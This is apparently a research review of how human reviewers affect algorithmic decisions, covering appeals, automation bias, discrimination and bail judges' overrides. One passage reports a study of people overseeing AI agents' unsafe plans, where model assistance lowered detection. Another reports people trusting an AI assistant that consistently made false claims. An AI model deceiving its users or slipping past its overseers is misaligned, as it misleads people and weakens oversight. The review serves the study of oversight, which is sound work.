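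The two kinds of appeal did about equally well, even though the first kind, in the fully automated version, sent Kim's objection back to the software with no person involved. The appeal to a human reviewer scored higher on only one of the seven points, whether the procedure was ethical. This counts against the idea that people mainly want a human. Neither appeal convinced participants that Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the rating for voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with the first kind and −0.65 with the second.

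Martin and Waldman found that offering an appeal raised a decision's perceived legitimacy more when the outcome was bad. For vignettes with a bad outcome, such as an insurer refusing a claim, the average legitimacy rating was −4.07 with no safeguard and 17.89 when the person could appeal to a review board. For good outcomes, the average rose only from 33.23 to 35.83. The 22-point gain after a bad outcome may be overstated, because it compares two surveys with different participants. In the survey that tested the appeal alongside other safeguards, decisions with an appeal were rated 8.33 points higher than those with a simple notice, averaged over good and bad outcomes.

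This agrees with Tyler's view that a fair procedure helps people accept a loss, but the appeal did not fully make up for the bad outcome. It also did little when the software had done something people considered wrong. When participants read that the decision rested partly on the person's race, an appeal raised the average after a bad outcome only from −43.59 to −33.17.

Other studies of appeals have had mixed results. Horvath and colleagues found that a right to appeal raised acceptance and perceived fairness in the UK. But Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made the decision seem fairer.

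### When people can choose the software

A reviewer can add legitimacy only if people think less of software on its own, and they don't always. For *Worse Than Human?*, a 2021 law review article, Bambauer and Risch asked about 4,000 Americans whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to make a decision about them, concerning a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and then let the person switch.

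Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, by two law professors, reports that 52.2% of respondents chose the algorithm overall. This figure depends heavily on how often the survey gave the algorithm an advantage. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the price was the same. When people knew nothing about either side's error rate and everything else was equal, 65% chose the human. People therefore tend to prefer a human when all else is equal, but many will give that up for a cheaper, faster or more accurate decision. Preferences also varied with the stakes, as 56% wanted a human to decide on a traffic fine, while 58.4% preferred the algorithm for a bank loan.

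Bambauer and Risch offered no option with a reviewer, so their results show how people feel about replacing a human with software, not about adding a human to it. In a laboratory experiment on sharing out money, *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) found that more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but participants viewed the humans' decisions more favourably. By contrast, six experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* found that people thought an AI was fairer than a human when the decision went against them, because they saw the AI as unemotional.

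When people see automated decisions as less fair than human ones, giving reasons can narrow the gap without a reviewer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) ran experiments with 4,250 participants on three kinds of public decision, and no reviewer took part in the automated ones. Giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and reasons that addressed the individual case closed most of the gap between them. The holiday hosts had asked for much the same kind of explanation.

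## Do reviewers catch errors, as people expect?

Eight of the 21 holiday hosts expected officials to correct the software's errors. This expectation combines the ideas that a second check can only help and that a person will notice what the machine missed. But a reviewer can notice many of the machine's mistakes and still make the decisions worse overall by changing some that were right.

### The arithmetic of a second check

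Suppose software gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, like the diagnostic tool that Langer, Baum and Laux imagined. A reviewer then reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

The intuition that two checks are better than one comes from a different calculation. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer judges every case for herself and is right 80% of the time, whatever the software answered. Both will be wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, which sounds much better than the software's 10. But they will disagree in 26 cases, with the reviewer right in 8 and the software in 18. If her answer is always used, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To get down to 2 errors, she would have to know which 8 of the 26 disagreements she was right about.

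Gaube and colleagues describe overseeing software as signal detection, in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong. A reviewer who is told to be more suspicious will catch more errors but also overrule more correct answers, and one who is more cautious about overruling the software will do the reverse. To catch more errors without overruling more correct answers, a reviewer needs better cues or more skill in reading them.

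The result also depends on which cases reach her. Suppose she hears only appeals, and half of the appealed decisions are wrong. Out of 100 appeals, the same reviewer fixes 40 decisions and spoils 10. She would do harm if she checked every decision, but she does a lot of good when she hears only appeals, at least for people who know they can appeal.

The calculation also counts all errors as equally harmful, but a welfare office might not. If the office thinks wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, a reviewer who checks refusals and catches half of the wrong ones can overturn up to about 28% of the correct ones before she does more harm than good.

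### What happens when people check software

An experiment with doctors closely matched the imagined case. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 2026). The system classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, but the participants classified only 81% correctly. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of the system's correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors.

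The researchers then lowered the system's accuracy to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants did better than the failing system but worse than people who judged the same recordings without its advice. On the last ten recordings, when every recommendation was wrong, they still got 58% right. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. A real system would probably fail more gradually, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have other information to use.

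In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people know which recommendations to change. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked on a national maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and an estimate from a statistical model or another person. Some participants had to submit the estimate as it was, while others could change it. Those who could change it did so 63% of the time, but their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not change it.

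That loss is small, but participants were also worse at correcting the largest errors. They changed 60% of the worst estimates, which were at least 26 percentiles off, and 64% of the rest. When they changed one of the worst estimates, they moved it less than they moved the others. They probably couldn't tell bad estimates from good ones, because they had the same nine facts as the model. A student who did much better than those facts suggested would have looked like any other. Even so, participants favoured human monitoring of algorithms that make important decisions, with an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

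*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

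Whether a reviewer improves on the software alone depends on who is better at the task. When the AI was better, people and AI together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

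They illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When they classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read papers on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also covered the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The tasks included creating content as well as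 making decisions, and results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examines where people and recent models go wrong. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, most of them about overseeing AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. These are not decisions about people, and the researchers chose questions that models often get wrong. Without help, panels of three raters answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly.

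The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78%. The raters' errors also overlapped less with a model's errors than Sonnet's did with those of Google's Gemini. This supports the belief that a person notices things a machine misses, and suggests that a person makes a better second check than another AI does. But nobody could reliably pick the right answer. Shi and colleagues tried rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer in 260 setups, and the best rule for each setup still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

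Showing the raters suggestions from a model did not solve this. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% when they chose from a short list of Sonnet's answers. With a different kind of help from Gemini, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The raters also failed to recognise more of the unsafe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the help caused the drop. The raters with Gemini's help still scored slightly higher than Gemini alone, because they also agreed with more of its correct answers.

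| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Questions about AI safety, with Sonnet | 65.3% | 62.5% | 61.7% | Shi and colleagues |
| Questions about AI safety, with Gemini | 63.4% | 62.5% | 64.5% | Shi and colleagues |

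### Automation bias

Automation bias is one reason people with AI miss errors they might have caught alone. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result from it. A reviewer makes a commission error if she acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by sending an investigator to a family that the software wrongly flagged. She makes an omission error if she fails to act because the software raised no alarm. People can also have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and ignore useful advice after seeing the software make a mistake.

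Estimates of how often automation bias occurs vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

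The bias looks much milder in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work. Medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in 29 they did the reverse. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

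Junior doctors gained much more from AI in another study, *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), where they classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Help from the language model DeepSeek-R1 cut their most common mistake from 88 cases to 21, but 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) went from right to wrong.

The radiologists' steep drop is for cases in which the suggestion was wrong, while the 7% and 4.1% are shares of all cases, including the many in which the AI was right. A reviewer who follows every wrong recommendation from software that is 95% accurate would go wrong in only 5% of all cases, but she would catch none of the software's errors.

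People may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In an experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many official systems make agreeing easy. In Catalonia, staff who use RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, press one button to confirm its assessment or another to change it. They agreed with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions were correct, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024).

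Reviewers can even miss errors in plain view. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four right answers, which should have earned an 8, and others saw one, which should have earned a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had.

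When the proposed grade was too low, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. A regression put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too high, who had proposed it made no significant difference. The study found that teachers deferred more to the AI only when the error hurt the student, whom a reviewer is supposed to protect.

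Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of this effect to how capable and responsible the teachers thought the AI was. But the teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on such qualities even when the grade was too low, so it is unclear why those ratings would make them defer to it.

### The call screeners who resisted faulty scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for risk. A fault discovered later had caused some of the tool's data to come through as zeros, so the screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

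The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Calls that should have been in the highest risk group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed. The caseworkers who then visited the families agreed with the screeners, offering services in more than half of the underestimated cases in that range and in 15% of the others.

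Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners dropped 43% of the cases that the tool had marked by mistake, but also 34% of all marked cases. The reviewer in the worked example would need a much wider gap between those two rates. However, dropping a correctly marked case is not necessarily an error here, because the score measures only some of what a screener has to consider.

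De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners did so well, but they suggest several reasons. The screeners could hear the call and look up the family's records, which were still correct when the tool's copy was wrong. They had time to do so and had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. People hired later might rely on the score more. The tool also did not explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or it might have persuaded the screeners not to look at the records.

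The error was also unusually easy to catch because, like the holiday host's out-of-date licence, it came from bad data that someone could check against a better source. The study does not show that the screeners could tell when a correctly calculated score was a bad prediction, which is harder because nobody can look up whether a child will come to harm or a borrower will repay. Sele and Chugunova's participants did badly at this harder kind of problem.

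### Discriminatory recommendations

People may also hope that a reviewer will stop software from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

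Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals were as likely to follow it as the others were to follow the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

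Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice influenced each choice only weakly, but that was enough to change who was at a disadvantage.

The professionals' stated preferences also influenced their choices, as much with an AI as without one. Both Italians and Germans said they preferred applicants from their own country, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. So a reviewer who overrides a recommendation may add discrimination instead of removing it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

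In another hiring experiment, people followed a biased AI much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that participants advised by an AI that favoured certain races picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. The 90% is a maximum, so the gap between the two experiments may be smaller than it looks. People did not cancel out the AI's bias in either experiment.

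### When reviewers notice errors

Comparing the call screeners with the Zurich students suggests that reviewers do best when they have information the software lacks. Gaube and colleagues note that poor attention, motivation or training can make an overseer miss a cue, but more attention will not help if the cue is not there. A credit officer who sees only the applicant's score and the data behind it is in the students' position, while one who can also phone the applicant or ask for a newer record is closer to the screeners'.

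Some researchers have hoped to reduce automation bias by making reviewers judge each case before they see the recommendation. Half of the participants in the heart sound experiment did this, and it did not help. They got 52% of the last ten recordings right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, so they must have abandoned some of their own correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell as the system got worse, although their unaided accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues think that reading about the system's 96% accuracy in earlier tests may have led these participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

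Reviewers may also need feedback that tells them when they were right. Without feedback, participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones, so they seem to have noticed a problem. But they ended up trusting the assistant that made the false claims as much as others trusted a helpful one. Many reviewers get little feedback. A credit officer who lets a wrongful refusal stand will never learn that the applicant would have repaid, and the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they could not tell whether decisions had turned out well.

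Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that a warning made people without medical training less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The Italian and German professionals also read a warning, but they did not follow the generic AI any less than the fair one.

The reviewer's ability also matters. Police and others who use facial recognition often rely on a person to check the software's matches. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which David Dobolyi and colleagues found that the software performed about as well as the people who scored highest on tests of face recognition. People vary widely in this ability, so an organisation that assigns the checks to whoever is free will often choose someone less accurate than the software. In the pooled experiments, human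 involvement made the results worse when the software was more accurate than the person.

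## Do reviewers weigh individual circumstances?

Many people believe that software sorts them into categories while a human considers their particular case. Eight of the holiday hosts, for example, expected officials to see the "shades" of a case. This is different from correcting an error, because the software may have handled its data correctly but lacked an important fact, such as an applicant's new job. The reviewer has to learn that fact and decide how much it should count.

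### What people think software leaves out

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) had 228 American workers on Mechanical Turk each read one of four short stories about a decision at work, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Lee expected people to think that assigning factory maintenance work and scheduling café shifts needed mechanical skills, and that hiring engineers and evaluating call centre staff needed human skills, such as intuition and the ability to recognise emotion. A pilot survey of 21 people supported this. The 228 participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker.

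| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Hiring | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences were large for hiring and evaluation but not significant for maintenance work and shifts. Lee had predicted the opposite on fairness, reasoning that human bias can affect decisions more when they call for judgement. Instead, participants worried that software would search for keywords, miss qualities that can't be measured, and fail to make exceptions. One wrote that an applicant "could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases". Even the café story drew a similar complaint, that the algorithm would not account for how far the worker had to travel or what plans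 he had already made.

Participants who read about a manager said that judging staff was his job and that he would have the skill and authority to do it. They mostly did not praise him for considering anyone's circumstances. So they compared software whose limits they could easily imagine with a manager they trusted because of his position. The instructions may have widened the gap by defining algorithms as sets of rules that a computer follows, which makes them sound inflexible.

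Newman, Fast and Harmon's *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020) reports laboratory experiments and a randomised experiment inside an organisation. People judged an algorithm's personnel decision less fair than an identical decision by a human because they thought algorithms reduced employees to numbers and ignored qualitative information and context.

Patients also worry that a machine is less able than a human to account for what is distinctive about them. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiments, people were less willing to use care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. This reluctance was stronger in people who saw themselves as more unique. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured belief, also linked the reluctance to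 this worry.

The reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision, which suggests that people think a human provides the missing attention to the individual. But it also disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, without adding a human. Andrea Bonezzi, quoted by NYU Stern, the business school where he works, recommends that physicians "verify and endorse" what the AI recommends, to build trust. A physician's endorsement might reassure patients even if she hasn't considered anything distinctive about them.

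People also weigh this concern against others. Critics pointed out that participants clearly preferred an AI known to outperform the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had claimed only that people are reluctant to use medical AI when all else is equal.

Patients may overestimate how well they understand their doctors' decisions. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report experiments with 2,699 people. They attribute resistance to medical AI partly to algorithms seeming like a black box, and partly to people wrongly believing they understand how doctors decide. A patient may feel sure that her doctor weighs her particular case without knowing what the doctor considers.

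### Do people expect computers to prefer general rates?

People who think machines judge by category might expect a computer to prefer general rates to facts about the individual. English, Denison and Friedman (2022) tested this in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, which reports six experiments with 2,664 Americans. In most of them, the Blue Bus Company was on trial after a bus killed a woman's dog. Some participants learned a general rate, for example that the company ran 85% of the buses in the area. Others learned that a witness who was right 85% of the time had seen a blue bus. Both groups then predicted whether a human judge and an autonomous computer would find the company guilty.

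People are known to favour a witness over statistics in their own verdicts. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Gary Wells, 67% of participants would rule against a bus company on a witness's word, but only 8% would do so based on the company's share of the buses, although both kinds of evidence made it 80% likely that the company was responsible.

The first four experiments showed cartoon pictures of the judges, and participants expected the computer to favour the witness about as much as the human judge would. In the fifth, which used only text, participants expected the human judge to be 0.53 points more likely, on a seven-point scale, to act on the witness than on the general rate, but expected no significant preference from the computer. The sixth experiment showed cartoons to only some participants. Without them, the expected preference for the witness was 0.72 points for the human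 and 0.05 for the computer. With them, the computer's rose to 0.47. English and colleagues suspect that the cartoons made people think of the computer as a character in a story.

So participants expected the computer, at most, to give a fact about buses in general as much weight as a fact about this bus, never more. They also thought the computer was more likely than the human to convict, and this result was more consistent, appearing in all six experiments and with either kind of evidence. English and colleagues suggest that people think a computer cannot feel doubt. If they are right, people may want a reviewer partly because she would hesitate, even if she knows no more about the case than the computer does.

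The human preference for facts about the individual can also be a mistake. In a classic problem from research on judgement, 85% of a city's taxis are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was green. Out of 100 accidents, she would correctly call 12 of the 15 green taxis green, but would also call 17 of the 85 blue ones green, so she is right in only 12 of the 29 cases (41%) where she says "green". Most people follow the witness and neglect the general rate, and a reviewer who did the same would usually be wrong.

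### The broken leg

A strong argument for letting people depart from a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, a critic of human judgement. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' predictions with predictions made by formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include any, but anyone can see that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

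The example works because a broken leg is such decisive evidence. At a 90% chance, the odds are nine to one that the professor will go. To make him more likely to stay home than go, a new fact must be more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays in as on evenings when he goes out. A broken leg easily passes this test. A remark that he looked tired at lunch probably does not, even though it is true and missing from the formula. A reviewer who hears it should become slightly less confident but keep the prediction.

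Meehl thought that clinicians rarely had such an advantage. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later tally of 136 studies, in which informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5%. These studies compared clinicians with formulas, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer and can keep it in ordinary cases. But this helps only if she can tell ordinary cases from those where an unusual fact makes the formula wrong.

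Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quotes, made a more radical objection in the 1940s. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on the causes at work in his own life. Many people who dislike being scored probably feel something similar. But an official who does not know those causes still has to decide, and if statistics on similar people are no guide to this person, neither is her own experience with similar people.

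### How bail judges used what they knew

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how often judges' extra knowledge helps them improve on an algorithm's recommendations. Their data cover 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores, based on details such as age and criminal record, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included facts the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant had a telephone or showed signs of mental illness. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

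A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people in general, not because she knows something about this defendant. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared the misconduct of those people with that of the 80% the algorithm scored as safest. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

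Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. But the city's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, which shows how that whole group behaves after release. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate misconduct under the algorithm.

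The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than random release would have. The 69% is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points, but a simpler comparison also suggests that the judges overall did worse than random release. Of the people they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone.

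The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and were no more experienced, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. To find out what the better judges did differently, the researchers trained one model to imitate their decisions and another to imitate those of the worse judges, using only the information the algorithm had. The two models performed almost identically, but the better judges outperformed their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs. Both groups therefore made similar use of the information they shared with the algorithm, and the difference between them probably came from private information that the algorithm lacked.

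The worse judges seem to have given weight to the wrong facts. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors in their reports, even though those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, they gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

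Events outside a case also affected judges' decisions. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, even though that case gave them almost no information about those defendants. The better judges' release rate did not detectably change.

These results do not show what a judge could learn by listening. The judges usually decided from the report, before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. A judge would probably have learned of a defendant's equivalent of the broken leg only if an officer had written it down. The Allegheny call screeners, who did well when scores were faulty, could hear the call and look up the family's records. The study also measures accuracy by misconduct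 alone, because the law allowed these judges no other aim. Many reviewers have wider duties, and a reviewer who releases a risky defendant out of compassion is not making a prediction error.

Angelova and colleagues cite research on other professions, which is also mixed. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse staff, and doctors usually had no measurable justification for departing from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. In a study of radiologists, AI predictions improved decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

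### Stereotypes and selective use of advice

A reviewer who thinks she is weighing someone's circumstances may be reacting to the person's race, or to facts associated with it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released. Each worker saw profiles of 25 defendants whose real outcomes the researchers knew. Some workers also saw a risk score from a model that used five facts, such as age and previous convictions. The profiles gave those five facts plus race and gender, which were the only information the workers had that the model did not use.

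Workers who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score alone. Among defendants who neither missed court nor were arrested again, workers who saw the score wrongly rated 14.8% as high risk, compared with 17.7% for workers without it and 10.1% for the score alone. Workers who expressed more confidence in their predictions did slightly worse.

Workers also used the score differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, it moved predictions 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, it moved them about 60% of the way for both. Workers went above the score in 30.0% of their predictions for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants.

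Green and Chen found that race itself did not significantly explain why workers went above or below the score. Workers went above it for defendants with more arrests and convictions, who were more often Black. But the score already included those convictions, so the workers counted them twice. Any reviewer could easily make this mistake after seeing a striking fact in the file without knowing whether the score already includes it.

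These were laypeople, but some evidence about real judges is similar. Alex Albright, an economist, found that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. Evidence from Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, is harder to interpret. Green and Chen say Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the change found no effect on racial disparities, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, say the same study found that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar ones for Black defendants.

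Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told participants that the score was 95% accurate and came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to rely on.

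In the first experiment, with 605 citizens in February 2020, only about 12% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, whether an algorithm or consultants had produced it. Almost 80% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Most people preferred a written description of the person to a score. The teachers were invented, so it is unclear whether these choices were right, but people who believed the 95% figure should have given the score more weight.

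The second experiment, in March 2020, tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname instead of a typically Dutch one. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher with the Moroccan name go, compared with 8.6% for the Dutch name. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak. The gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they expected this gap. It was no larger when the score came from an algorithm.

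Civil servants did not show this pattern. In the third experiment, in February 2021, 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent let the lowest-scoring teacher go in 5.0% of cases when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. They were also less likely to follow an algorithm's score than one from consultants. The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that flagged applications for extra checks partly by nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold at other times.

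In the scandal, tax employees checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask families for more information. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations were discriminatory.

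## Are reviewers merciful or open to persuasion?

Suppose a woman claims a benefit three days late because she was in hospital. The software has the dates of her stay, but the rules make no exception for illness, so it correctly refuses her. A merciful reviewer would accept the claim even if she had offered no argument. A persuadable reviewer might accept it because she phoned and argued well, and might refuse another patient in the same position who said nothing. A reviewer can be both, like a credit officer who approves a card because the applicant pleaded convincingly. Both mercy and persuasion require a reviewer with the power to depart from the rule, but persuasion also requires that the claimant have a chance to speak and some skill at it.

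### The hope of influencing a person

In a 2023 study, Lyons and colleagues reasoned that decision subjects want control over the process because it improves their chance of a good result, and that a human reviewer seems easier to influence than an algorithm. Thibaut and Walker had also explained the wish for control by self-interest, but their disputants hoped for a just result, which is not always a favourable one. Lyons and colleagues' theory would explain why people with a greater desire for control preferred human review more strongly in their online study. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence her and made sure that she understood.

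Influence and understanding are different aims. An applicant who wants the reviewer to understand may have a document that the software never saw, and any reviewer who took it into account would satisfy him. One who wants influence may hope the reviewer will change her mind on the same facts. The link with desire for control fits both aims. It is also a correlation between a personality trait and a preference, so something else about these people could explain it.

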